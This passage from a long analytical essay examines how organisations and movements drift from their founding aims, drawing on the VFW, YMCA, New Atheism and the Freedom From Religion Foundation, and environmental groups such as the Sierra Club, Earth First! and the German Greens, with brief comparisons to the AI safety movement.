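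The Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), an American association of former soldiers, is a much weaker case. In 1981 two sociologists applied Michels's iron law to it, using participant observation and interviews. They divided its members into a ruling group and a "drinking membership", and concluded from its history that its goals had moved from nationalism, fellowship and special benefits for members to political advocacy of veterans' rights. But VFW's *Who We Are* traces the organisation to groups that veterans founded from 1899 to secure rights and benefits, when they had no medical care or pension. The VFW may be reading its present purpose back into its past, but the sociologists also list benefits for members among its early goals. If the aim was to get veterans what they were owed, political advocacy is an obvious way to do that. The leaders may then have been closer to the founding aim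 than the members who came to drink, which Michels would not have expected.

### What set off the changes

After achieving its goal, the March of Dimes still had volunteers but no urgent task. The Townsend organisation still had a task, but fewer and fewer people thought it worth doing. The temperance union also lost much of its old base, but it became stricter, while the Townsend clubs became more sociable. The YMCA changed while it was growing, because it had found customers who wanted something other than religion. The VFW study identifies no comparable event.

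In these few cases, what an organisation's remaining supporters wanted from it is a better guide to what it did next than whether it had won or declined, much as resource dependence theory would predict. Donors to the March of Dimes gave to support a cause and stopped giving when the cause became vague, which pushed the charity back towards a definite aim. The YMCA's customers paid for a bed or an hour in the gymnasium, so they had no reason to object if the evangelism stopped. A frontier AI company that depends on subscriptions is more like the YMCA, so its safety aim may be most at risk when business is good.

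### How researchers chose the cases

These organisations are a poor sample, because sociologists had good reasons to study them rather than groups that closed or never changed. Some foundations plan their own closure, but groups that dissolve leave few records and nobody to interview. An organisation that does the same work for fifty years gives a sociologist little to explain. Suppose that a hundred campaign groups achieve their aims, and that seventy close, twenty continue on a small scale and ten adopt a new cause. If researchers study five of those ten, they will find that every group in their sample replaced its aim, although ninety of the hundred did not.

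The problem affects explanations as well as estimates of how often drift happens. Zald and Denton may be right that paying customers changed the YMCA, but their study alone cannot rule out that many religious societies had paying customers and kept preaching. Testing this would require comparing societies with and without such customers, regardless of whether their aims changed. A single history can still show that a particular sequence is possible and, if the records are good, which events came first. Sills's study has the advantage that he published it the year before O'Connor announced the charity's new mission, so he could not have chosen the charity because of that announcement.

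Later theorists also reused the same few cases. Sklair (1965), in *Participation and Movement Orientation*, tested a theory of change on a Canadian women's patriotic order, then cited published work on the Townsend movement and the polio foundation as further, indirect support. A year later, Zald and Ash drew on the same body of studies for their propositions, so the Townsend clubs cannot count as independent confirmation of them.

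*Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association* (Hudson, 1978) is a rare account of an organisation that kept its goals. The association's unpaid board kept professional staff out of the key policy decisions. Supervisors often earned less than the professionals, so staff had little financial reason to seek larger departments to run. The association also tried to hand each of its programmes over to another organisation, and succeeded often enough that no group of staff could build its power on one. These rules address the pressures that Michels described, but this too was an unusual case, and nobody has counted the associations that had similar rules and drifted anyway.

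## The atheist movement: rapid growth, then a split over what it was for

New Atheism, a campaign against religion that flourished online in the 2000s, had no single organisation running it. It therefore left no charter, membership records or accounts of the kind that allowed a sociologist to compare what the March of Dimes and the YMCA did with what they had promised. It began with bestselling books by Sam Harris (2004), Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett (both 2006) and Christopher Hitchens (2007), who argued that religious belief was unfounded and often harmful. Many of their American readers had their own grievances. Polls found that most Americans would not vote for an atheist president, and religious groups were trying to get creationism into schools. These readers found each other through blogs and forums.

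Religion Watch's *Whatever happened to the atheist movement?* (2025) summarises a study of the movement by Steven Kettell, a political scientist at the University of Warwick, published in *Politics and Religion*. Kettell examined two decades of blog posts, talks, interviews, podcasts and videos by people in the American movement, and compared its history with a life-cycle model that movement scholars often use. In that model, people with scattered grievances unite behind shared goals and build formal organisations. The movement then declines, because it has won, failed or become part of the establishment.

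The atheist movement followed the early part of the model closely. Its aims were to make atheism respectable and to win equal treatment for people without a religion. In 2007 Dawkins's foundation started a campaign encouraging atheists to be open about their views, an idea borrowed from the gay rights movement. The Secular Student Alliance grew from 129 campus groups in 2009 to 328 in 2012, and tens of thousands of people attended the Reason Rally in Washington that year. Activists argued over whether to ridicule religion or work with moderate believers, but they could tolerate that disagreement because it was only about methods.

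After that, the movement stopped following the model. It had grown quickly online, alongside older secular groups, and no organisation had the authority to set its policy or decide who spoke for atheists. Formal organisations also split, but their rules determine who keeps the name and the money.

### A label that left the politics open

Kettell explains the break with the idea of an empty signifier, a label with no settled meaning that people can fill with their own. "Atheism" partly fits this description, because it specifies disbelief in gods but leaves almost everything else open. A libertarian might join because churches tell people how to live, and a socialist because churches defend the powerful, and each could assume that the other shared the rest of their outlook. This made recruitment easy while the movement mainly criticised religion, but once members had to decide about something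 else, their shared disbelief gave them no way to settle it.

In 2011 the blogger Rebecca Watson posted a video in which she said she had felt uneasy when a man propositioned her in a lift at four in the morning, during an atheist conference in Ireland. She received misogynistic abuse, and Dawkins told her to grow a thicker skin. The argument soon widened to how the movement treated women, a question that the case against God did not help to answer. Some atheists thought that harassment was keeping women away and wanted conferences to adopt rules against it, while others thought that feminists were exaggerating the problem to take over the movement.

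The following year another blogger, Jen McCreight, proposed Atheism Plus, which would combine atheism with campaigns against sexism, racism and homophobia. Its manifesto, reproduced in Scott Alexander's 2019 Slate Star Codex essay *New Atheism*, describes social justice as "a logical consequence of atheism". Richard Carrier, a prominent supporter, publicly disowned any atheist who rejected the new movement's values. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that atheism is a claim about what exists and has no social programme.

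Part of Atheism Plus looks like a justified revision. A movement that needs members has good reason to make its meetings safe for women, and even someone who cared only about the rights of non-believers could have accepted that change. The wider programme is harder to defend on the basis of those rights alone. Its supporters argued that religion had created and sustained most racism and sexism, so an atheist ought to oppose these as well. If they were right about the history, this was a reason to oppose racism that rests on religion, but it did not make every worthwhile campaign against racism part of an atheist movement's work.

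Some of their opponents went at least as far in the other direction. In 2015 American Atheists, one of the older organisations, began attending the Conservative Political Action Conference, an annual gathering of the American right. That was easy to justify, since persuading conservatives to accept atheists would have served the original goal. But in 2023 David Silverman, who had led American Atheists at the time, called for a "Secular Christianity" that would unite atheists and believers against "wokeism". Someone who had joined to reduce the influence of religion could hardly have accepted a plan to promote any kind of Christianity. In the same year Ayaan Hirsi Ali, once a well-known New Atheist, announced that she had become a Christian. Hers was not a case of drift, because she said openly that she had changed her mind about the belief itself as well as the politics.

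Religion Watch notes that by then both camps had found their closest allies outside atheism. A second Reason Rally, in 2016, had drawn a disappointing crowd.

### The resignations of December 2024

The same quarrel later reached the Freedom From Religion Foundation (FFRF), which was founded in 1978 and is the largest American group of its kind. In FFRF's *Honorary Board*, which introduces a panel of well-known supporters, co-president Dan Barker says the foundation's two purposes are to promote freethought (forming opinions about religion by reason rather than authority) and to defend the clause of the US Constitution that forbids an official religion.

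In 2024 FFRF published a blog essay in which Kat Grant, a former legal fellow, argued that a woman is anyone who says she is one. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist on the honorary board, wrote a reply that defended a biological definition of sex and claimed that transgender women were more likely than other women to be sexual predators. FFRF published the reply in late December, then removed it after a backlash. According to Religion News Service's *Freedom From Religion Foundation dissolves honorary board in spat over trans issues*, Coyne, Dawkins and the psychologist Steven Pinker resigned from the honorary board, and FFRF then dissolved it.

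Coyne wrote in his resignation letter, posted on his blog as *I resign from the Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2024), that he and others had warned FFRF three times about "mission creep" into progressive politics, though he still supported its work on church and state. Pinker argued in his own letters, reproduced in Coyne's *Steve Pinker resigns from the Freedom of Religion Foundation* (2024), that FFRF could defend the rights of transgender people without endorsing doubtful claims about biology, and that it should let people disagree about those claims on its own pages.

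In *Freedom From Religion Foundation supports LGBTQIA-plus rights*, FFRF called supporting those rights an "indirect component" of its mission, saying that many attacks on them are attempts to write religious doctrine into law. It said publishing Coyne's article had been a mistake and that it was reviewing its guidelines. Freethought Blogs' *FFRF and Jerry Coyne* (2025) defended the article's removal partly on factual grounds, arguing that Coyne's comparison ignored biased policing of minorities.

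FFRF's activities give little support to the charge that it had abandoned its purpose. *Year in Review* (Barker and Gaylor, 2024) reported that FFRF's lawyers had sent more than 500 formal complaints in ten months, most of them to public schools. FFRF was also suing Louisiana over a law that required every public classroom to display the Ten Commandments. It gave $10,000 to each of two abortion funds and a $50,000 award to the Human Rights Campaign, which works for gay and transgender rights. Supporters of secular government could accept those grants to the extent that the grants opposed laws based on religious doctrine. They might have been puzzled by the $10,000 FFRF gave for relief in Gaza, but that was a small sum.

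That defence does not cover the dispute over what a woman is, because people without any religion disagree about that too. Grant's essay and Coyne's reply were equally remote from the separation of church and state. The removal mattered more to FFRF's other purpose, freethought. Someone who cared about freethought would probably have left the article up and published a rebuttal beside it, although a campaign group may reasonably refuse to host claims it thinks are false and harmful. Drift has to be lasting, so a single deleted article is weak evidence of it. New guidelines that excluded dissent on subjects outside FFRF's two purposes would be stronger evidence.

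The people who funded FFRF were mostly on its side. In 2024, 11,000 of its 40,000 members answered its survey. They named reproductive rights, civil rights and women's rights as their top concerns, and 96 per cent supported same-sex marriage and civil rights for gay and transgender people. State representatives elect FFRF's executive board, whereas the honorary board lent it famous names. Resource dependence theory would predict that losing Dawkins would harm FFRF less than offending its members. But FFRF did not necessarily act out of fear for its income, since its leaders appear to have held the same views as its members.

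### Why the movement shrank

Google searches for New Atheism stayed high from late 2009 until early 2014 and then fell. In *Once again, the superstitionists proclaim the death of New Atheism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026), Coyne attributed the decline to the movement's success. He wrote that it had done its job and moved on, and compared it with the campaign for women's suffrage. For *Is New Atheism really dead?* (2019), he had asked other prominent atheists for their views. Dennett replied that people who have said something true and persuasive need not keep repeating it. Pinker attributed the notion of a New Atheist movement to defenders of religion, but thought the ideas were winning.

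This is probably true of some of the writers. Coyne spent three years on a book about faith and science and grew tired of making the same case. It is less convincing for the people who organised student groups and a rally. People who leave because they have won have little reason to fight one another, and the fighting started before the decline. McCreight proposed Atheism Plus about two years before searches began to fall.

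The movement also may not have caused much of the rise in disbelief. The share of American adults with no religious affiliation rose from 16 per cent in 2007 to just under 20 per cent in 2012, then to a record 32 per cent in 2022. So it rose faster after the movement's best years than during them. Coyne himself says that Americans' rejection of organised religion was well under way by 2008. The books may have had a delayed effect on people who read them as teenagers, but there is no way to separate that effect from other causes in these figures.

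Whether the movement won depends on its aim. In Skeptic Ink's *Contra Coyne on New Atheism's success* (2026), the atheist blogger David Osorio used the comparison with suffrage against Coyne, arguing that the suffragists continued until the law changed, whereas the New Atheists changed minds and stopped. Coyne has a fair case if the aim was persuasion, but if it was equal treatment and a secular state, the movement stopped early, as the lawsuit in Louisiana suggests. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that the share of Americans who thought religion was gaining influence rose sharply between February 2024 and February 2025, though they were still a minority.

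Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex that the movement's energy went into social justice politics. He collected data on Google searches, traffic to atheist websites and word counts from the New York Times. Interest in debating creationism fell throughout the period, but searches for "atheist", visits to the newer blogs and newspaper mentions rose until about 2012 and dropped steeply around 2016. Alexander argued that many activists had wanted to explain why other people held views they found terrible. He thought they had blamed religion during George W. Bush's presidency and later blamed racism and sexism, an explanation that better suited the Democratic coalition because many of its voters were religious. He called New Atheism a "failed hamartiology", meaning a failed theory of where sin comes from. Jacobin's *Why New Atheism Failed* (2024) similarly blames the movement's attempt to explain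 too much by religion.

The blogs are Alexander's best evidence. Pharyngula, once the most popular atheist blog, had become mostly political, and many of the old atheist bloggers had moved to The Orbit, a site that described them as committed to social justice. He also noted that a selection effect may make atheists seem hostile to progressive politics, because the progressives among them stopped identifying primarily as atheists. But search totals cannot show whether the same people changed their interests or one group left as another arrived. To test his theory, a researcher would need to follow individual bloggers, donors or commenters over time. The theory also explains little about the atheists who moved right.

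National polarisation could explain both movements. Between 2004 and 2014 the average gap between Republicans and Democrats on ten political values rose from 17 to 31 percentage points. The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *What Became of Atheism, Part One* that associating with New Atheism began to hurt liberals, especially at universities and in journalism. This accounts well for where the split fell, but polarisation affected every American movement, and many survived it. It also only partly explains events elsewhere. In Britain, according to Christianity Today's *New Atheism Is Dead*, only 20 per cent of adults in 2020 agreed with a comparison of religious faith to an evil plague, and one researcher said the angry hostility of the New Atheist years was over.

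Alexander later offered a more general theory in the Astral Codex Ten essay *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*. He argued that while a movement is growing, newcomers can gain status by starting a newsletter or a conference. When growth stops, they can gain status only by taking it from someone else, so they accuse the leaders of betraying the cause. The atheist movement fits this theory only loosely. Student groups were still multiplying when the argument over Watson's video began, although searches had already levelled off.

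Kettell's theory has weaknesses too. The word "atheism" was as vague in 2006 as in 2012, so its vagueness cannot explain the timing of the split. "Feminism" and "environmentalism" are also vague labels, and the movements that use them have lasted for generations. Kettell also relied on what activists published, and angry people publish more than contented ones. The vague label and polarisation probably caused the split together. Polarisation made it urgent to decide what atheists stood for, and neither the label nor any organisation could provide an answer both sides would accept.

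### What became of the idea and the organisations

The belief, the online movement and the older organisations had different fates.

| Measure | Around the movement's height | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with no religious affiliation | Just under 20% in 2012 | 28% in 2026 |
| Americans willing to vote for an atheist president | 54% in 2012 | 60% by the end of the decade |
| Google searches for New Atheism | High until early 2014 | Much lower |
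| FFRF's paying members | Fewer than 20,000 in about 2014 | About 40,000 in 2024 |

Religious disbelief is spreading more slowly than it was. The figure of 28 per cent for the religiously unaffiliated comes from Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation*. PRRI, another pollster, found the same share in 2025 and called it a plateau. Gallup, whose figures are lower, recorded a new high of 24 per cent that year, according to Christianity Daily's *Gallup*. Religion Unplugged's *U.S. Religious Decline Stalls, But No Revival Detected Among Young People* (2025) dates the levelling off to about 2020. None of these figures is a count of atheists, because the unaffiliated include many people who believe in God but belong to no church.

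The older organisations kept working. In May 2024 FFRF, the American Humanist Association and the Secular Coalition for America held a joint reception in Congress (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *With Wit and Humor, Secular Organizations Host Inaugural Congressional Reason Reception*). In November 2025 FFRF still reported 40,000 members and had just stopped a school sports coach in Ohio from leading group prayers (FFRF, 2025). The organisations have partly split along political lines. The American Humanist Association withdrew an award from Dawkins in 2021 over his comments about transgender people, while Religion News Service places the Center for Inquiry, another secular group, on the opposite side.

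FFRF may have survived because so much of its work has a definite result, such as a school stopping prayers. It counted 179 such victories in the first ten months of 2024, and members who disagree about gender can still agree on those. The drawback of this work is its narrow focus. A visitor to an FFRF gathering, writing in The Lamp's *The Faithless Faithful*, found little interest in spreading unbelief outside the courtroom, which had been the New Atheists' main activity. It is also unclear whether the young readers of the 2000s joined FFRF, since the average age of the members who answered its survey was 66.6.

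### Whether "AI safety" is a label of the same kind

"AI safety" also unites people who reject the same thing, severe harm from advanced AI, but leaves open most of what follows from rejecting it. A company can call a filter for offensive answers a safety measure, and a campaigner can call a ban on larger models one too. As with atheism, this breadth makes it easy to recruit people who would not join one another's organisations.

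The label "AI safety" does commit people to more than "atheism" does. Someone who has stopped believing in God has nothing further to do as an atheist, whereas preventing harm is a task, and evidence can show that one method works better than another. If a safety test repeatedly missed dangerous behaviour, people with very different politics should be able to agree that it was a bad test. But the largest disputes are about what would happen if a cautious company stopped building frontier models, or if governments halted the work altogether, and there is much less evidence about those questions. A shared commitment to AI safety may do almost as little to settle them as shared atheism did to settle disputes about feminism.

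One way to find out is to ask two people who both say they work on AI safety, but disagree about such a policy, what result would change their minds. If they name the same result, they share more than a label, but if neither can name one, their agreement may end when they have to decide on a policy.

AI safety also has far more formal organisations than New Atheism had. METR's commitment to publish evidence about AI risks is much more specific than the label "AI safety", and METR can keep it whatever happens to the wider movement. Such organisations could survive a split, as FFRF did. A campaign or online community held together mainly by the label would be more vulnerable to one, particularly if the American parties took opposite sides on AI. If Republicans and Democrats in such a group kept working together for several years after the parties divided, the comparison with New Atheism would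 look much weaker.

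## The environmental movement: professional staff, party politics and repeated splits

Environmentalists have had memberships, journals and budgets to fight over, whereas the New Atheists had little to divide except a label. Environmentalists have also had many organisations to choose from. *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*, by Andrews and Edwards, listed 738 groups in North Carolina alone in 2002. A member who thinks one group has drifted from its aims can join or found another, which lets researchers compare the two groups' later records.

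### Brower and the reactor at Diablo Canyon

John Muir founded the Sierra Club in California in 1892 to preserve wild land in the American West. Its executive director, David Brower, resigned in 1969. Rootes (2015), in *Exemplars and Influences*, gives the club's mounting deficit as the immediate reason, but Brower also disagreed with its board over nuclear power. The club had voted to accept a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon on the Californian coast, in a bargain that spared the Nipomo Dunes further south, and Brower publicly regretted the vote.

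The board's bargain was defensible to anyone who cared only about wild land, since it gave up one stretch of coast to save another. Opposing reactors anywhere was a new cause for the club, so the man who left in this split was the one who wanted to widen its aim.

Brower founded Friends of the Earth in San Francisco the same year, and in 1971 it became an international network of self-governing national groups. The American group became a leading opponent of nuclear power, but it also fell into quarrels, partly because Brower controlled it from California. Its membership fell from nearly 30,000 in 1980, when he had to resign as president, to 17,000 in 1986, when he left its board. The British group did much better. It had not planned to recruit a mass membership, but in May 1971 its activists left a load of non-returnable bottles outside the London headquarters of Schweppes. So many people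 telephoned that the group had licensed more than seventy local groups by 1973. Its national membership rose from 18,000 in 1981 to 111,000 in 1991. According to Rootes, its influence peaked with the Climate Change Act of 2008, for which it had campaigned.

Although Brower had lost his job, the Sierra Club largely adopted his position. It turned against new reactors in 1974, and its members later elected him to the board.

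### Earth First! and its newcomers

Dave Foreman worked for the Wilderness Society, an established conservation group, and was losing faith in it. In 1980 he and some friends founded Earth First!, which had no officers or by-laws. According to Lee's *Earth First!* (1995), most of the early members were conservationists from the American Southwest, many of them former lobbyists, who believed business had captured the government. They held that every species has an equal right to exist, and they were willing to sabotage machinery to protect wilderness.

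As Earth First! grew, it attracted younger people, mostly from the West Coast, who had learned their politics in trade unions and the peace movement. They thought the destruction of forests and the mistreatment of people had the same causes. Foreman's supporters thought human welfare was a distraction. The Earth First! journal printed articles that welcomed AIDS as a check on population, and Foreman wrote in favour of sending illegal immigrants home. At the annual gathering in 1987, members of an anarchist group argued with the novelist Edward Abbey, who had inspired the movement, over his call to close the borders. That night other members marched around the camp cracking a whip and chanting "Down with humans."

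Judi Bari, a former union organiser, wanted loggers and environmentalists to unite against the timber companies. In April 1990 she renounced tree spiking, the practice of driving metal into trunks to deter sawmills, because it could injure the workers she hoped to recruit. A month later a bomb exploded in her car and left her disabled. The protests she had planned for that summer drew more than 3,000 people, and police arrested over 150, but redwood logging continued almost without interruption. In August Foreman asked for "a no-fault divorce", and the journal's staff resigned soon afterwards.

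Lee and Rootes disagree about why Earth First! split. Lee says the two sides had different aims, with one wanting to protect wilderness for its own sake and the other wanting to remake human society. Rootes says they disagreed about tactics, and that Foreman's side left because the others' insistence on non-violent protest was making Earth First! ineffective. Lee's account fits the journal's quarrels better, because they were mostly about what the journal should cover. Judged by the founding doctrine, Bari's side changed the aim when it stopped treating people as one species among many. Bari could still have defended the alliance with loggers as a way to save trees, but one summer was too short to test whether it worked.

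The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was not the main cause of the split, although it put fifty agents on the case for more than two years and arrested Foreman in May 1989. Foreman thought the divisions had been beyond repair since the 1987 gathering, before the infiltration began. The prosecution may even have delayed the open break, because for almost a year he avoided criticising the movement in public to present a united front at his trial.

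Afterwards Foreman's side published *Wild Earth*, a journal that proposed to restore at least half of North America as wilderness. Foreman also coined the term "rewilding", which conservationists now use worldwide. The side that kept the Earth First! name tried to prevent another clique by limiting how long anyone could edit its own journal. Lee reports that this led to near chaos and that many subscribers left. But its activists kept protesting in the redwoods, and in 1999 the federal and Californian governments bought the Headwaters Forest, which Earth First! had spent years defending.

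### The Czech Rainbow Movement under pressure

In the Czech case, outside pressure came before the split. After the 1989 revolution, environmentalists entered the government, and public money and foreign foundations supported their groups. The Rainbow Movement, based in Brno, campaigned mainly against the Temelín nuclear plant. Václav Klaus became prime minister in 1992 and removed environmentalists from office. By 1995 the security service had listed several environmental groups as subversive. The state would not fund controversial campaigns, and nearly all of the Rainbow Movement's campaigns were controversial. The foundations were also moving their money further east.

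Members drew opposite conclusions from the loss. The national office wanted to look respectable, lobby officials and win back funders. The Brno branch wanted to work with anarchists and campaign on human rights, which it thought would attract younger supporters. In 1997 about thirty veteran activists left to found Nesehnutí. Both groups survived, but the Rainbow Movement became more professional and kept to environmental work, while Nesehnutí relied on volunteers, spent little and took up causes such as Tibet and Shell's conduct in Nigeria. One activist thought both approaches were important but said a single organisation could not pursue both.

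This sequence is the reverse of the one Kretschmer described, in which splits are common when money is plentiful. But this is only one case, and the evidence comes largely from interviews with 25 members several years later, when each side had a departure to justify. Some members had also been uneasy about blockades since the first protests at Temelín. Losing money and access probably forced the movement to choose between two existing tendencies that it had previously been able to support together.

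### Bargaining with governments

In 1993 the North American Free Trade Agreement divided the American movement without breaking up any of its large organisations. The National Wildlife Federation, the Environmental Defense Fund and several others supported it after the Clinton administration added an environmental side agreement. They argued that Mexico would grow richer and enforce its laws better, and that groups that refused to bargain would get nothing. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace opposed it, fearing that factories would move wherever the rules were weakest and that foreign investors would challenge environmental laws.

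The supporters won the vote and also got a commission in Montreal that investigates complaints about unenforced laws, though it cannot compel a government to act. The opponents were right about the investors. In 2000 a tribunal ordered Mexico to compensate an American company that local authorities had stopped from opening a hazardous waste site. The agreement's replacement, in force since 2020, greatly narrowed investors' right to bring such claims. Both sides wanted cleaner air and water and disagreed about how a trade treaty would affect them. Critics accused the supporters of selling out to corporate donors, but the dispute was about method, and neither side had to abandon its aim to take its position.

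The German Greens were divided over whether to govern. The party formed in 1980. Rootes describes it as an electoral coalition that ranged from environmentalists and pacifists to Maoists, brought together partly by the prospect of state funding in proportion to votes. It entered the national parliament in 1983. The "realists", led by Joschka Fischer, wanted coalitions with the Social Democrats. The "fundamentalists", among them Jutta Ditfurth, thought that a party in office would end up running the system it had promised to change. Fischer became environment minister in the state of Hesse in 1985, and the coalition there collapsed in 1987 over a nuclear fuel plant.

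In 1990 the western Greens won less than 5 per cent of the vote and lost all their seats in the national parliament. The realists then became the stronger faction. By 1991 the party had given up the rotation of office, which was meant to prevent a class of career politicians. That year it reformed its structure, and Ditfurth left to found the Ecological Left. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998. In office they passed laws that subsidised renewable electricity and set an end date for nuclear power. They also supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, although non-violence had been one of the party's founding principles. Fischer argued that preventing mass killing in Kosovo mattered more than avoiding war.

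An environmentalist who joined in 1980 could conclude from those laws that the realists had been right, while a pacifist who joined the same year could reasonably say that the party had drifted. Ditfurth's party kept its principles but has never won more than a few seats in local councils, so it achieved little of what either the environmentalist or the pacifist wanted.

### Opposition to nuclear power

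Many environmentalists began opposing nuclear power before climate change was a major public concern, because they worried about accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. It has since become clear that coal, long the main alternative, kills far more people per unit of electricity and heats the planet. Critics therefore see goal displacement, in which groups keep opposing reactors out of habit after the case for doing so has weakened. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 while still burning coal. Friends of the Earth in the United States went to court that year to stop the Diablo Canyon plant from running past 2025.

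Opponents of nuclear power have better arguments against building new plants than against keeping old ones open. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, and spending the same money on wind and solar power might have cut emissions sooner. But most of the money a working reactor will ever need has already been spent, and closing it usually means burning more gas or coal for some years. An organisation that opposes new and existing plants equally firmly, whatever would replace them, is probably treating opposition as an end in itself. Finland's Green party changed its position and came out in favour of nuclear power in 2022.

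How far this counts as drift also depends on the organisation. Opposition to nuclear power was close to a founding aim for Friends of the Earth and the Rainbow Movement, so persisting with it may be a mistake without being drift. For the Sierra Club it was a means of protecting nature, and the club had already shown that blocking one source of power without considering what will replace it can do harm. According to a timeline on its website, the club helped to stop dams in the Grand Canyon in the 1960s but did not oppose the coal plants on Navajo land that would supply the power instead.

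### From volunteers to lobbyists and lawyers

Environmentalists have long complained, as Foreman did, that paid staff push volunteers aside and care more about keeping the organisation going than about what its supporters want. The argument for staff is that the movement's victories created work that amateurs could not easily do. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 gave American environmentalists rules to enforce, so they needed people who could read a permit and argue in court.

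Andrews and Edwards tested some of these claims by telephoning a random sample of their North Carolina groups, 59 per cent of which responded. About 42 per cent of the groups had no paid staff, 31 per cent combined staff with volunteers, and 27 per cent relied on staff alone. The three types of group differed little in their environmental beliefs. All-volunteer groups were somewhat more likely than mixed groups to believe that nature has value regardless of its use to people. But all-staff groups were more concerned than mixed groups about pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that professionals make a movement timid. The mixed groups reported the most success at mobilising people.

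However, the groups rated their own success, and the survey covers only one point in time. A radical group that hired staff and became moderate would look the same as one that had always been moderate.

Histories of particular organisations can follow such changes over time, and their evidence is mixed. Friends of the Earth in Britain set up specialised campaign departments and became more participatory in the same years, after a staff revolt that gave its 250 local groups more power. In the United States, the largest groups spent heavily on negotiating a climate bill with companies and legislators, but it failed in the Senate in 2010. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that they had neglected to build support outside Washington. If she is right, the professionals kept their aim but lacked the support they needed to achieve it. Legal work may also depend on volunteers. In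 *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself* (McDonnell, 2026), the club's director, Loren Blackford, says that having chapters across the country lets it establish its right to sue in almost any court.

### Alignment with one party

American environmentalism had support from both main parties in the 1970s and 1980s but is now one of the country's most partisan issues. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that this was avoidable. Environmentalists allied themselves with Al Gore and other Democrats without also seeking out rising Republicans. Two defeats then gave their opponents something to rally against. One was a 1993 energy tax that exempted favoured industries and did not target greenhouse gases. The other was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an international climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected.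 Environmental groups also adopted their allies' positions on unrelated subjects, so fewer people could agree with them on everything.

The essay's best evidence is that the division was still incomplete in 1995, when only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change. Environmentalists might have persuaded the others to listen. The essay also compares the United States with Europe and East Asia, where the environment is less partisan in some countries, but this evidence is weaker because electoral systems differ. Rootes shows that proportional representation and public funding helped Green parties in Germany and Australia, while Greens in the United States have had only modest success in local councils and, rarely and briefly, at state level. An American environmentalist who wants a national law has to work through one of two parties and cannot control how the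 other responds.

Karpf (2025), a social movement researcher who sits on the Sierra Club's board, blames Republican leaders. *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement* argues that they turned against the cause and left environmentalists no direct way back to the consensus of the 1970s. AI Impacts agrees that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame, but concentrates on environmentalists' choices because other activists can learn from them. The two accounts are partly compatible. Republican hostility can explain why an alliance with Democrats was attractive, but not why an environmental group needed a position on abortion.

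AI Impacts compares AI safety now with environmentalism in the 1960s, when most of the public did not yet have a firm view. It advises AI safety advocates to make friends in both parties and avoid taking positions on other issues, but it also warns against relying too much on a single historical case. The advice is easy to follow while both parties will still listen. A group that one party has already rejected would have a harder decision, since it might have to weaken its proposals to get that party to listen again.

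### The Sierra Club's disputes since 2017

The Sierra Club has argued about its scope more than once. In the 1960s, one of its directors dismissed Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides as a distraction from protecting wilderness. The latest argument began in 2017, when, according to Deseret News (2025), executive director Michael Brune urged members to look beyond conventional environmental issues and connected pollution with low wages. The club now also works on issues such as voting rights and criminal justice. Its board announced in Sierra Club (2022) that it supported reproductive health care for all. That policy replaced an older one that treated population growth as an environmental problem, so the club had already taken a position on reproduction.

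The Sierra Club's leadership was in turmoil over the same years. Brune resigned in 2021 amid disputes over Muir's racism, alleged discrimination at work and the independence of local chapters, according to Roth (2023) in the Los Angeles Times. The next permanent director, Ben Jealous, faced a $40 million deficit and cut about a tenth of the staff in three rounds, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The board dismissed him in August 2025, Inside Climate News reported in *After Turmoil and No-Confidence Votes, Sierra Club Terminates Ben Jealous*. Bloomberg News' *Sierra Club Received Sex Harassment Complaint Earlier This Year* (2025) described an employee's complaint of sexual harassment and bullying. Jealous said he was the victim of racial discrimination. In Bravender's *Sierra Club staff says boss’s ouster is ‘a relief’* (2025), some staff said they hoped the club would now refocus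 on protecting the environment.

In November 2025 a New York Times investigation blamed the Sierra Club's decline on its broader agenda. According to SEJ's digest of the article, *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, the club had lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, called this figure misleading because the club had changed how it counts. She put the current total at 3.38 million, including active email lists, and said the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. Neither count shows how many people pay dues. Consumer prices also rose by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024, so the fundraising increase may be smaller in real terms.

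The charge that the club stopped working on the environment is weak. In February 2026 it joined a suit against the Environmental Protection Agency for scrapping the legal basis of its limits on greenhouse gases, and it still campaigns against individual coal plants. Newsroom America's *Sierra Club Touts 2026 Advocacy Wins, Legal Fights Against Trump Administration* (2026) summarises a year-end email in which the club counted nearly 200 legal filings. The club also reported that 85 per cent of its endorsed candidates had won, but a group can raise that figure by endorsing likely winners.

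Blackford told McDonnell that the club would not retreat from social justice, because most coal plants stand in poor or non-white communities whose support the club needs. On this argument, social justice work is a means of closing coal plants, and the club could test that by checking whether plants close sooner where it has such allies. The need for support explains work on pollution in those communities much better than it explains a position on criminal justice. Karpf offers a broader defence, that every generation decides for itself what environmentalism should be. By that standard, no change that active members supported could count as drift.

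Karpf is more persuasive about the internal trouble. He thinks the pandemic probably caused more than half of it, because video calls replaced the meetings where volunteers and staff had learned to trust one another. The new complaints procedure and higher salaries described in the Times article had little to do with the club's campaigns. The club may have lost some members over its wider agenda, but a deficit and a director accused of harassment could have produced much of the same turmoil in an organisation that campaigned only to protect trees.

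### What splitting cost and gained

Participants lost years of work to the splits. The staff of the Earth First! journal spent much of 1988 to 1990 mediating quarrels, and Friends of the Earth in the United States lost more than two-fifths of its members in six years of infighting. But several splits also produced an organisation that did something the old one would not. The Sierra Club was unlikely to found an international network against nuclear power, and the Rainbow Movement's national office did not want to campaign for Tibet.

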